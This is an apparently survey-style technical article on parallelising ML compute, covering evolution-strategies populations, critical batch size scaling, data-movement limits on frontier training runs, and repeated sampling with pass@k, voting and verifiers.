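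Training with 30 randomly changed copies of a model can work even if none of them is better than the original. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found that partway through training on small Sudoku puzzles, nearly every copy scored below the original, yet the original continued to improve. In a space with billions of dimensions, all the random changes have almost the same length, so moving that far damages every copy by a similar amount. The remaining differences in score still indicate which directions are better.

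Averaging then strengthens the useful part of the update relative to the rest. Dailey and colleagues show that, on a simple slope, the update moves an average distance α in the best direction however many copies there are. With d weights, it also moves a distance of about

α√((d − 1)/N)

in directions that do not help. For seven billion weights and 30 copies, this is about 15,000 times the useful movement. It does little harm, because most directions barely affect the model's performance on the task.

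When the slope curves downward, the expected gain per round with N copies is roughly A − B/N, where A is the gain from useful movement and B/N is the loss from the rest of the movement. If A is 1 and B is 10, the gain is 0 with 10 copies, 0.67 with 30, 0.90 with 100 and 0.99 with 1,000. In the Sudoku experiment, the measured gain levelled off at about 30 copies. More machines could finish each round sooner, up to one or more per copy, but more copies would not greatly reduce the number of rounds. This assumes a fixed step size. By the same formula, more copies could allow larger steps, which might reduce the number of rounds.

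With a tenth of the usual noise, more of the copies beat the original, but training was slower because small, erratic variations in the score hid the differences between good and bad directions.

The number of copies needed depends on the model and the method. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model with 0.5 billion weights got worse late in training with 8 or 16 copies but kept improving with 32 or 64. For models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, 16 copies did nearly as well as 64. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) improved several models with only two copies by not converting scores to standard deviations from the mean. That conversion always turns two unequal scores into +1 and −1, so the model moves equally far whether the scores differ by one question or a hundred.

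*Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that searching all the weights of a large language model directly is ineffective and unstable, because a small population's update points almost entirely in useless directions. Dailey and colleagues also calculate that the update points mostly in useless directions, but they show experimentally that it can still improve a model steadily.

Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, attribute the success of small populations to low effective dimension, meaning that a few directions account for most of the improvement. Work on other training methods supports this. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, adapted 18 language models by adding one learned list of numbers at each layer, the same for every question. Average accuracy on 17 tasks rose from 62.0% to 74.6%, matching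 a standard method that trained roughly a hundred times as many numbers. They conclude that the pretrained models already had most of the ability the tasks required.

### How pretraining changes the search

Solution density depends on where the search starts and how it draws candidates, and pretraining changes the starting point. When Gan and Isola applied RandOpt to models without pretraining, accuracy stayed near zero at every size. With pretraining, RandOpt did not help a model with 0.1 billion weights, helped one with 0.5 billion a little, and produced much larger gains at about 1.5 billion and above. Larger models also take more compute to pretrain, so the comparison across sizes does not separate the effect of size from that of training.

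Evolution strategies show a similar but less consistent pattern. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reports that pretraining a language model with evolution strategies requires large populations, whereas a few dozen copies are enough after pretraining. But Dailey and colleagues trained a network with 60,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits from a random start using only 16 copies per round, so small populations can work without pretraining, at least on an easy task.

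Compute spent on pretraining can thus reduce the compute that many later searches need. But pretraining still requires a long series of updates, which must finish before RandOpt's single round can begin. RandOpt also had diminishing returns on Countdown, where its accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of copies and then began to level off. Gan and Isola suggest that further gains may require weights farther from the pretrained ones, where good settings may again be too rare to find by random guessing.

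## Experiments on splitting the training of a model

### A chain of updates

Each update in pretraining is a step of gradient descent. The training program takes a batch of examples and calculates, for each one, how the model's error would change if each weight changed slightly. It averages these gradients, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and starts on the next batch. Thousands of machines can share a batch because its examples don't depend on one another, but they can't compute the next batch's gradients until the weights have been updated.

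The batch size therefore determines how much of the training can run in parallel. Training on a trillion tokens takes a million updates with batches of a million tokens, but only 100,000 with batches of ten million. If the model learned as much per token from the larger batches, engineers with enough machines could finish ten times as soon. Beyond some batch size, however, the model learns less per token.

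### Why larger batches stop helping

The true gradient is the average over all possible training examples, and a batch only estimates it. Suppose that in one direction the true slope is 1, and the slopes for single examples vary around it with a standard deviation of 10. An average over 100 examples is typically off by 1, which is as large as the slope. An average over 10,000 is typically off by 0.1. With a million examples the error falls to 0.01, but the update hardly changes, because the estimate was already nearly right.

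McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out how much progress one update can make. If the update has step size ε and the batch contains B examples, the expected loss afterwards is approximately

L − ε|G|² + ½ε²(GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

L is the loss before the update and |G| is the length of the true gradient. GᵀHG measures how sharply the loss curves along that gradient. The term tr(HΣ) adds up the disagreement among examples in every direction and gives more weight to sharply curved ones. Moving downhill gains ε|G|², and overshooting costs the last term, whose noisy part shrinks as the batch grows. With the best choice of ε, the loss falls by

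ΔL = ΔL_max/(1 + B_noise/B), where B_noise = tr(HΣ)/GᵀHG

ΔL_max is the improvement from an exact gradient, and B_noise is called the gradient noise scale. In the example with one direction, B_noise is 10²/1², or 100. A batch of ten examples gives 9% of the best possible improvement, a batch of 100 gives 50%, and a batch of 1,000 gives 91%, so a larger batch can add at most the remaining 9%.

Over a whole run, smaller improvements mean more steps. If S_min is the number of steps with exact gradients, a run with batch size B needs about S_min(1 + B_crit/B) steps, where B_crit, the critical batch size, is roughly the average noise scale. Multiplying by B gives the number of examples, E_min(1 + B/B_crit), where E_min is the number that very small batches would need. Together these give the trade-off between steps S and examples E:

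(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

At the critical batch size both brackets equal one, so the run takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. A batch a tenth as large takes 11 times the minimum steps but only 1.1 times the minimum examples. A batch ten times as large takes 1.1 times the minimum steps and 11 times the minimum examples. An engineer already at the critical size can therefore at most halve the number of steps, however many machines are available. The search still needs many steps because even an exact gradient describes only the slope at the current point.

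McCandlish and colleagues tested the formula on eight tasks, including image recognition, language modelling and the video game Dota 2. The noise scale predicted the largest useful batch size to within an order of magnitude. The largest useful batch ranged from tens of thousands of images for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, to millions of moments of play for Dota 2. It also rose during training, because the true gradient shrinks as the model improves and takes more examples to estimate. McCandlish and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation makes many unfounded assumptions, but defend it because it fits the results well.

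### More data allows larger batches

A large training run usually combines a large model with a large amount of data, so researchers can't tell from its records which of the two allows larger batches. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, made the first large set of measurements that separated the two. They trained language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights on web text, using batches of 64 to 16,384 sequences of 512 tokens. For each batch size, they tuned the training settings and counted the steps needed to reach a target loss. For each model size, the target was the loss reached with a batch of 256 sequences after training on about 20 tokens per weight.

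For the largest model, the fitted number of steps is 3,897 + 43,400,000/B, which has the same form as the 2018 trade-off. The table gives some values from this curve.

| Batch size, in sequences | Steps to the target loss | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 173,000 | 22.7 billion |
| 1,024 | 46,300 | 24.3 billion |
| 4,096 | 14,500 | 30.4 billion |
| 16,384 | 6,500 | 54.9 billion |

The first fourfold increase in batch size reduces the number of training steps by a factor of 3.7 and uses 7% more data, while the last reduces it by a factor of 2.2 and uses 81% more.

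Zhang and colleagues define the critical batch size as the largest batch that needs at most 20% more steps than perfect scaling from a batch of 256 would predict. For this model it is about 2,500 sequences, or 1.3 million tokens. Under the 2018 definition, which allows the data to double, it would be about 11,100 sequences. Critical batch sizes from different papers can therefore differ severalfold because of the definitions alone.

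The critical batch size grew with the amount of data but hardly at all with the size of the model. When Zhang and colleagues held the data at about three billion tokens, an eightfold increase in model size raised the critical batch size by only about 20% on their fitted curve. For a model with 302 million weights, 14 times as much data multiplied it by about 3.5. They also argue from theory that once a network is wide enough, widening it further barely changes the course of its training. In a newer scaling law from *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026), the relation between batch size and steps also depends on the data but hardly on model size.

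The fitted rule for data is

critical batch size = 22.91 × D^0.47

with the batch in sequences of 512 tokens and D in millions of training tokens. (The paper gives D in billions, but its table of forecasts matches only millions.) For one trillion tokens, the rule gives a batch of about 7.75 million tokens and a run of 129,000 steps, before the 20% overhead. For ten trillion, it gives 22.9 million tokens and 437,000 steps. Ten times the data thus needs about 3.4 times as many steps, even if the number of machines grows enough to keep the time per step constant.

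This is a long extrapolation. The rule is based on values of D from the runs with a batch of 256, the longest of which used about 25 billion tokens. One trillion tokens is 40 times as many, and ten trillion is 400 times as many.

Other measurements suggest that the result also depends on the test. For 10.4 billion tokens, the rule gives a critical size of about 0.9 million tokens. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) used that much data and a newer training method. Its best losses with batches from 256,000 to two million tokens were within 0.004 of each other, so all of those batches counted as below the critical size. Zhang and colleagues, however, count training steps, and late in training a small gap in loss can take thousands of steps to close. The measure of quality matters too. For models that predict what users will do next, *Scaling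 Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) reports a critical size of about 570 when judged by loss, and about a third of that when judged by how well the model ranks its top suggestions.

### Raising the batch size during a run

Zhang and colleagues kept the batch size fixed throughout each run. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) studied how the critical size changes within a run, using saved copies of two OLMo models, with one billion and seven billion weights. They started several branches from each copy, each with a different batch size, and trained each branch on two billion more tokens. They defined the critical size as the largest batch size whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the losses with smaller batches.

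In both models, the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. The gradient noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude, and in the larger model didn't follow the same trend. Engineers usually calculate a simplified noise scale, which assumes plain gradient descent and equal curvature in all directions. Language model training violates both assumptions. The trade-off between steps and examples may still hold when the simplified noise scale fails to predict it.

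The levelling off affects the extrapolation to ten trillion tokens because, if the critical batch size stops growing, ten times the data needs about ten times the steps instead of 3.4 times. Merrill and colleagues leave open whether their curve is compatible with a rule like Zhang's. Their loss tolerance was arbitrary, and longer branches might have given runs with larger batches time to catch up.

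Since small batches are needed only early on, Merrill and colleagues trained a model with one billion weights on about 660 billion tokens while raising the batch size. They began with 1,024 documents per batch and doubled the number after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion. This run took about 89,000 steps, 43% fewer than the 157,000 for a run that stayed at 1,024. Its final loss was slightly lower, 2.543 compared with 2.549. A run that used 4,096 documents from the start took 75% fewer steps than the run at 1,024 and ended at 2.551.

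On questions from standard tests, the run with small batches remained slightly better than the other two. Each schedule had only one run, so differences this small could be partly due to chance. The saving in steps is certain, but it may come with a slight loss of quality.

AI companies already raise the batch size during training. According to *Adaptive Batch Size Schedules for Distributed Training of Language Models* (Lau, Li and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI trained GPT-3 with batches that grew from 32,000 to 3.2 million tokens. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens. Its batches started at four million tokens, soon grew to eight million, and were 16 million for the last 12 trillion tokens, which makes about 1.1 million updates in total. For 15 trillion tokens, Zhang's rule would allow batches of about 28 million. Lau and colleagues report that developers mostly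 choose batch sizes to suit their hardware, so Meta's choice doesn't test the rule.

### Optimizers that tolerate larger batches

The critical size also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. Adam, the usual choice, adjusts the step for each weight separately. Newer optimizers such as Muon, SOAP and Shampoo adjust the steps for a whole table of weights together. Shampoo and SOAP also estimate how the gradients of different weights vary together.

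*The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (2025) tested full Gauss-Newton, an idealised method that uses much more complete information about curvature. With large batches, it reached the target loss in 5.4 times fewer steps than SOAP. It also had a much larger critical batch size than existing optimizers, and the number of steps it needed fell almost in proportion as the batch grew. These results are an estimate of what better optimizers might achieve, and the method itself is not ready for large models.

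Among practical optimizers, Muon works better with large batches than AdamW, a common version of Adam. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Muon with large batches reached a lower loss than AdamW with smaller ones, and without loss spikes. The large-batch runs also increased the batch size early in training, so the gain was not due to Muon alone.

Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, compared five optimizers on 1.7 billion tokens of text, tuning each separately at every batch size. SOAP had the lowest loss with batches from 128,000 to one million tokens. At two million, Shampoo was best and SOAP was third. An optimizer ranking made at one batch size may therefore not hold at the larger batch sizes engineers use to finish training sooner.

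They also found that a tiny part of the weight space causes much of the harm from large batches. Partway through a run with batches of 128,000 tokens, they raised the batch size 16-fold, which worsened the loss. They then repeated the change but kept the small-batch updates in the 768 most sharply curved of about 85 million directions. This removed between 35% and 59.5% of the added loss over the next 8% of training. Keeping the small-batch updates in 768 random directions instead changed the added loss by at most 3%. The usual rules multiply the step size by the same factor in every direction when the batch grows, but Dang and colleagues show that sharply curved directions with little noise need a larger increase. Better rules might therefore raise the critical batch size without changing the model or data.

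Taking fewer steps saves time only if each step doesn't become much slower. Muon's extra calculations typically add 10–20% to the time per step when a large model is spread over many processors, according to *Turbo-Muon* (2025), though the share falls as each processor handles more examples. Optimizers that use more curvature information add more time. In *Runtime-Orchestrated Second-Order Optimization for Scalable LLM Training*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reduce the delay by doing the slowest matrix calculations on the host computer while the graphics processors (GPUs) continue training with slightly outdated results. They used this system to train a model with one billion weights on a single GPU, far below the scale at which the system would matter most.

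### How much training fits into three months

Training time depends on both the number of steps and how long each step takes. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) uses a theoretical model to estimate the largest training run that could finish in three months, measured in FLOP, the number of individual arithmetic operations.

Engineers can split a training step by giving each GPU different examples, different layers or different parts of the same layer. In sparse models, which use only some of their weights for each token, they can also give each GPU a different group of weights. Every method requires GPUs to exchange results, and this exchange grows relative to the arithmetic as the pieces of work get smaller. For example, a GPU that multiplies two n-by-n tables of numbers does n³ multiplications and moves about 3n² numbers in and out. Halving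 n cuts the multiplications to an eighth but the data movement only to a quarter, so each multiplication requires twice as much data movement.

Network bandwidth, the amount of data that can move per second, therefore limits training first. With Nvidia's H100 GPUs in ordinary servers, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that efficiency starts to fall at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. At that point, each GPU works at less than 80% of the rate it could sustain alone. Adding more GPUs would still speed up training, but each would contribute less.

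Latency, the minimum delay of an operation however little data it involves, sets a harder limit. Each training step must pass forwards and backwards through every layer, with two matrix multiplications per layer each way. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume 100 layers and nine microseconds per multiplication, including the network delay. A step then takes at least 400 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds, on any number of GPUs. About 2.2 billion such steps fit in three months. With four million tokens per batch, a run can process about 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens in that time. At 20 tokens per weight, the largest model that much data can train has about 430 trillion weights. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the largest possible run is about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

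Both the tokens and the weights in this calculation grow in proportion to the number of steps and the batch size, so the limit is proportional to

(batch size × time allowed)² / (number of layers × latency)²

Doubling the batch size quadruples the largest possible run, and cutting the time allowed from three months to one makes it nine times smaller. Latency is far from limiting runs like Llama 3's, since 1.1 million updates at 3.6 milliseconds each would take little more than an hour.

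The table shows how much various changes would raise the point at which efficiency starts to fall, for models that use all their weights on every token.

| Assumption for H100 GPUs | Efficiency starts to fall at |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Latency ten times lower | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Fast links within servers extended to the whole cluster | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Fast links everywhere and latency ten times lower | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |
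| Ordinary network, but critical batch size grows faster with compute | 3 × 10³³ FLOP |

The last row has the largest effect, but its evidence is the weakest. In the other rows, the critical batch size grows as compute to the power 1/6, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derived from the idea that a better model needs more examples to reveal its remaining errors. The last row uses a power of about 1/3, from measurements by DeepSeek. If the data grows as the square root of compute, as it does at 20 tokens per weight, Zhang's rule gives a power of about 0.24, between the two. If the plateau in the OLMo models lasted, the critical batch size would stop growing.

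Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider their estimates of the thresholds accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude, because the formula squares its inputs. They also assume that GPUs never fail and that work divides evenly among them. Both assumptions make the limits look higher than they are.

They assumed batches of four million tokens, but Meta has already used batches of 16 million, which in the simple formula raises the limit 16-fold if the number of layers stays the same. They also doubted that optimizers using curvature would ever be practical for the largest runs, but thought that such methods could greatly increase the critical batch size. Results with Shampoo, SOAP and Gauss-Newton support the claim about batch size, though only in small experiments.

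The largest training run in 2024 was about a hundredth of the size at which their model predicts problems, and the compute used in the largest runs was growing about 4.2-fold a year. If that growth continued, the largest runs would use around 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the end of 2026, a tenth of the first threshold in the table, and would reach that threshold about a year and a half later. Developers might run out of money before latency becomes a problem. At September 2024 rental prices, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars.

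## Experiments on drawing many answers from a language model

Compute can also improve a model's results after training. The simplest way is to ask the same question many times. Language models generate each token with some randomness, so their attempts differ, and one may be right even if most are wrong. The attempts are independent, so enough machines can run them all at once. The return on extra attempts depends on how rare correct answers are and whether anyone can recognise them.

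### Coverage

Coverage, which researchers also call pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose that each attempt at one problem succeeds with probability p. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 35% after ten attempts, 12% after 20 and about 0.003% after 100.

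Coverage of a whole set of problems rises much more slowly. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to thousands of answers per problem and found that coverage kept rising over four orders of magnitude in the number of attempts, often in a nearly straight line on a logarithmic horizontal axis. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. An open coding model from DeepSeek solved 15.9% with one attempt per issue and 56% with 250. If every issue had been equally hard for the DeepSeek model, 25 attempts would have solved nearly 99% of them.

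### How unequal problems produce a power law

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the slow rise in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. They examined Brown's records of small language models attempting 128 competition maths problems from the MATH collection. On each problem, the chance of failure fell exponentially as attempts increased, as the formula predicts. The average chance of failure across all problems followed a power law, because a few very hard problems accounted for a growing share of the remaining failures.

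After k attempts, a model has probably solved the problems whose p is well above 1/k and failed on those whose p is well below it. The unsolved share is then roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k. If the share of problems with p below any small value x is proportional to x^α, the unsolved share is proportional to k^(−α).

The Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between zero and one, makes this exact. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1), and a smaller α puts more problems near p = 0. Averaging (1 − p)^k over this distribution gives

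share unsolved = B(α, β + k)/B(α, β) ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × k^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and B(x, y) is Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y). The approximation holds for large k.

The table uses α = 0.3 and β = 1, which gives an average success rate of 23% per attempt. It compares this set of problems with one in which every problem has a 23% success rate.

| Attempts per problem | Unsolved if all problems are equally hard | Unsolved if difficulty follows the Beta distribution |
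|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 44.1% |
| 100 | less than one in 200 billion | 22.5% |
| 1,000 | practically none | 11.3% |
| 10,000 | practically none | 5.7% |

Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *When More Sampling Hurts* that under a power law with exponent α, halving the failures takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts. With an exponent of 0.3, that factor is about ten, so each halving takes about nine times as many new attempts as were already made. The factor would be two with an exponent of 1 and 1,024 with an exponent of 0.1.

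Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a set of problems with this kind of hard tail produces a power law and that, under mild conditions, a power law implies such a tail. Without the tail, the share of unsolved problems falls faster. For example, if no problem had a success rate below 1%, fewer than one in 20,000 would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts.

If the model can never solve some of the problems, coverage levels off below 100%. In Brown's records, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights made 10,000 attempts at each of 140 programming-contest problems and never solved 87 of them. The records can't show whether its chance of solving those 87 was zero or just very small.

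### Forecasting coverage

Developers often want to predict what thousands of attempts would achieve without running them. Many have fitted a straight line to coverage data on logarithmic axes and extended it. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) identify several faults in this method. The data points come from the same attempts, so their errors are not independent, and some points are much noisier than others. The early part of the curve may also have a different slope from the part being predicted.

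For example, suppose the unsolved share after k attempts is 0.7/k + 0.1/k^0.2. It falls from 80% after one attempt to 13% after ten, mostly because the first term shrinks. A straight line through those two points on log-log axes predicts 0.06% after 10,000 attempts. The actual share is 1.6%, because nearly all the remaining failures come from the second term, which shrinks slowly.

Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a Beta distribution to the number of successes on each problem and calculate coverage from it. They also give more attempts to the problems that look hardest, since coverage after 1,000 attempts is almost the same whether an easy problem has a success rate of 25% or 75%. Their forecasts were at least as accurate as those of earlier methods for every model and budget they tried. On real data, they could not separate the benefit of giving hard problems more attempts from that of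 the better fit.

Any such forecast still depends on an assumed shape for the hard tail. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that n attempts per problem determine coverage up to n attempts but generally not beyond, even with an unlimited number of problems. For example, if a model solves half of a very large set with one attempt at each problem, it might have a 50% chance on every problem, or it might always solve half of them and never the rest. Testing more problems once each cannot distinguish these cases, although a second attempt at each problem would raise coverage to 75% in the first case and leave it at 50% in the second.

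Singh and Singh calculated how much this matters for four of Brown's records with 10,000 attempts per problem. The table shows the share of problems unsolved after 1,000 attempts and the full range of values consistent with the results of 16 or 64 attempts. GSM8K is the set of school maths problems used in the RandOpt experiments.

| Problems and size of Llama 3 model | Unsolved after 1,000, from the full record | Range consistent with 16 attempts | Range consistent with 64 attempts |
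|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8 billion weights | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, 70 billion | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, 70 billion | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| Programming contests, 70 billion | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

With 16 attempts, the highest possible failure rate for the larger model on MATH is more than 2,600 times the lowest. With 64, the ranges are very narrow. These ranges leave out ordinary sampling error, which would widen them for a real test with about 100 problems.

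A Beta distribution fitted to 64 attempts did less well. For the smaller model on MATH, it predicted 8.7% unsolved after 1,000 attempts, compared with about 6.6% from the full record. For GSM8K, it predicted 0.001%, compared with about 0.2%. Nearly all the GSM8K failures came from one isolated hard problem, which a smooth curve cannot represent. The model solved that problem 13 times in 10,000 and every other problem more than a fifth of the time. Singh and Singh argue that researchers should publish such forecasts alongside the range that the data allow.

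### Why a vote stops improving

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt gives a correct answer. A user usually needs one answer, and choosing it without knowing which is right is called selection. A common method is to take a vote among the attempts, as RandOpt does among its copies.

Bay and Yearick explain why adding more attempts eventually stops improving a vote's accuracy. As the number of attempts grows, the frequency of each answer approaches the model's probability of giving it, so the vote settles on the model's most probable answer, even if that answer is wrong.

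Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and spreads its other attempts among many answers. A vote among 100 attempts picks the correct answer only about one time in nine, and a vote among 1,000 does so less than one time in 10,000. Coverage, however, exceeds 99.9% after 20 attempts. If no wrong answer had a probability above 10%, the correct answer would win nearly every large vote, even with its probability still at 30%.

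Voting accuracy on a benchmark therefore approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct. Bay and Yearick measured this on 500 MATH problems, using published records of 256 attempts at each problem by a Llama model with one billion weights. Single attempts were right about 27% of the time. Coverage reached 88%, but voting levelled off at 45% by about 64 attempts. On nearly half the problems, the model had produced a correct answer that the vote did not return. Bay and Yearick call the difference between coverage and voting accuracy the identifiability gap.

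The model gave the right answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so more than half of the vote's correct answers came from problems the model usually got wrong, but where its errors were spread across different answers. The gap between coverage and voting was smaller for the stronger Llama model with eight billion weights on GSM8K, where coverage reached 100% and voting reached 87%, up from 77% for single attempts. Voting helps in both cases, but accuracy stops improving after a few dozen attempts, while the compute used keeps rising.

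Many developers instead train a reward model to score the answers and return the one with the highest score. The limit of this method, as with any imperfect measure of quality, depends on how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. Brown and colleagues had already found that results from both voting and reward models stopped improving beyond several hundred answers.

More varied answers might raise the limit on voting. To get them, Bay and Yearick suggest more random sampling, different prompts or a mixture of models. They have described a test of whether more varied sampling and prompts help, but have not run it. Different models can still make the same mistakes. In an experiment Bay and Yearick cite, nine models acting as judges made such similar errors that their votes were worth only about two independent ones.

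### The effective number of samples

Drawing many answers to estimate a model's accuracy has a different limit. Attempts at the same problem share its difficulty, so ten attempts at one problem provide less information about the model's overall accuracy than one attempt at each of ten problems. Similarly, a pollster learns less about a country by asking ten people in one household than by asking one person in each of ten households.

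Let s be the average success rate over all problems, and ρ the correlation between the results of two attempts at the same randomly chosen problem. If p varies between problems with variance Var(p), then ρ = Var(p)/(s(1 − s)). The number of successes in n attempts has a variance of

n × s(1 − s) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Independent attempts at different problems would give only n × s(1 − s). The factor 1 + (n − 1)ρ comes from the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of attempts, each of which adds ρ × s(1 − s). For estimating accuracy, n attempts at one problem are therefore worth

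n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

attempts at separate problems. Bay and Yearick call this the effective number of samples. If ρ is 0.1, ten attempts are worth 5.3, 100 are worth 9.2 and 1,000 are worth 9.9. No number can be worth more than 1/ρ, or ten. In Brown's records for Llama 3 models, ρ ranged from 0.41 to 0.61, so 10,000 attempts at one problem told a tester about as much about average accuracy as attempts at two different problems.

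This ceiling applies to estimates of accuracy, not to coverage. It exists because problems differ in difficulty, not because later attempts repeat earlier ones. Bay and Yearick compared five separate runs on the same problems, and the correlation left after accounting for difficulty was 0.0007. Another attempt at a hard problem is therefore a fresh chance to solve it. The ceiling also assumes that the problems represent a larger population. A tester who cares only about a fixed list can keep improving the estimate with more attempts, but adding problems is better for estimating accuracy across the larger population.

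### What a verifier changes

A sound verifier removes the problem of choosing among answers. If a proof checker accepts only valid proofs, a program can return the first proof that passes, and its accuracy equals coverage. More attempts can then raise accuracy but never lower it, though each one uses more compute.

A flawed verifier gives a different result. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also accepts a wrong one with probability f. If the program returns the first answer that passes, that answer is correct with probability

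p/(p + (1 − p)f)

This formula doesn't include the number of attempts, so making more attempts raises the chance that some answer will pass without raising the chance that a passing answer is right. With f at 1%, a passing answer is right 99% of the time if p is 50%, half the time if p is 1%, and only 9% of the time if p is 0.1%. When p is 0.1%, a single attempt usually produces nothing that passes. A thousand attempts will almost certainly produce a passing answer, but it has a 91% chance of being wrong.

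Easy problems tend to produce an accepted answer early, so later accepted answers come increasingly from hard problems and are less reliable. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, sampling should stop well before the compute runs out. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that the best number of attempts was often below ten once they counted the harm from wrong answers. They used two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, whose tests check only some of the ways a program can fail.

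Weaker models also produced more wrong programs that passed. Stroebl and colleagues conclude that no amount of resampling can make a weak model as accurate as a single attempt by a sufficiently strong one. However, more thorough tests lower f and raise the limit on accuracy, and a perfect verifier removes it.

Errors of this kind also affect measurements of coverage. On a question with four options, random guessing reaches 94% coverage in ten attempts. In maths, automatic checkers usually compare only the final answer, so they can accept a faulty solution that happens to end with the right number. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a gap between automatic and manual marking that persisted as the number of attempts grew. False positives were more common on harder benchmarks, so gains on hard problems most need careful checking.

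### Spreading attempts over many problems

When a user has many problems and one budget, the order of the attempts matters. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) compares two policies. Solving to completion means attempting one problem until it is solved, then moving to the next. The paper's alternative, reset and discard, means attempting every problem once, discarding those solved, and repeating with the rest.

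Solving to completion can use up the budget on a single hard problem. When the power-law exponent α is below 1, an unlimited pool contains so many problems with tiny p that the average number of attempts per problem is infinite, and the number of problems solved grows only as the budget to the power α. Meir and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.34 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HumanEval. If that held for an unlimited pool, ten times the attempts would solve only 2.2 times as many problems. With reset and discard, every attempt in an unlimited pool goes to a new problem, so the number solved is proportional to the budget.

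A failed attempt is evidence that a problem is hard. If success rates across problems follow a Beta distribution with α = 0.3 and β = 1, the expected success rate on a new problem is 23%. It falls to 2.7% after ten failures and 0.3% after 100. Meir and colleagues prove that when the difficulties are unknown in advance, the best policy for independent attempts is to make one attempt per problem per round. The result also holds for flawed verifiers, as long as their rates of rejecting right answers and accepting wrong ones add up to less than one.

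For a pool of 1,000 problems with that distribution, ten rounds take about 6,100 attempts and solve about 560 problems. Working on each problem until it is solved would solve about 12 with the same number of attempts. In Meir and colleagues' analysis of a coding agent on SWE-bench Lite, reset and discard reached the same coverage with 17 to 36 times fewer attempts.

These savings are large partly because solving to completion is such a poor policy. A program that stopped after a success or ten failures on each problem would make the same 6,100 attempts and solve the same 560 problems. Working in rounds helps because nobody has to choose the limit of ten in advance, and the program will have tried the most promising problems whenever the budget runs out. All the attempts in a round can also run at once. In a finite pool, however, the last problems are still hard, and the order of attempts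 does not change the final coverage.

### Sharing compute between training and sampling

Companies that draw many samples from their models have reason to plan training and sampling together. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites a Google report that running trained models used 60% of the company's machine-learning energy between 2019 and 2021, before models that reason at length became common.

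Developers often follow the Chinchilla rule, named after a DeepMind model, and train on about 20 tokens per weight. This rule gives the best model for a given amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to use the model. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, and generating a token takes about two. A model half the size can therefore train on twice as much data and make twice as many attempts with the same amounts of training and generation compute.

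Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, looked for the best combination. One of their two methods models the loss as

E + A/N^a + B/D^b + G/k^c

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, k is the number of attempts, and the other letters are constants fitted to data. The terms represent an irreducible error and the errors due to limited size, limited training data and limited attempts. Making the model smaller raises the second term but lowers the third and fourth. Their other method predicts coverage directly, using a Beta distribution of difficulty. Both favoured much smaller models trained on far more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

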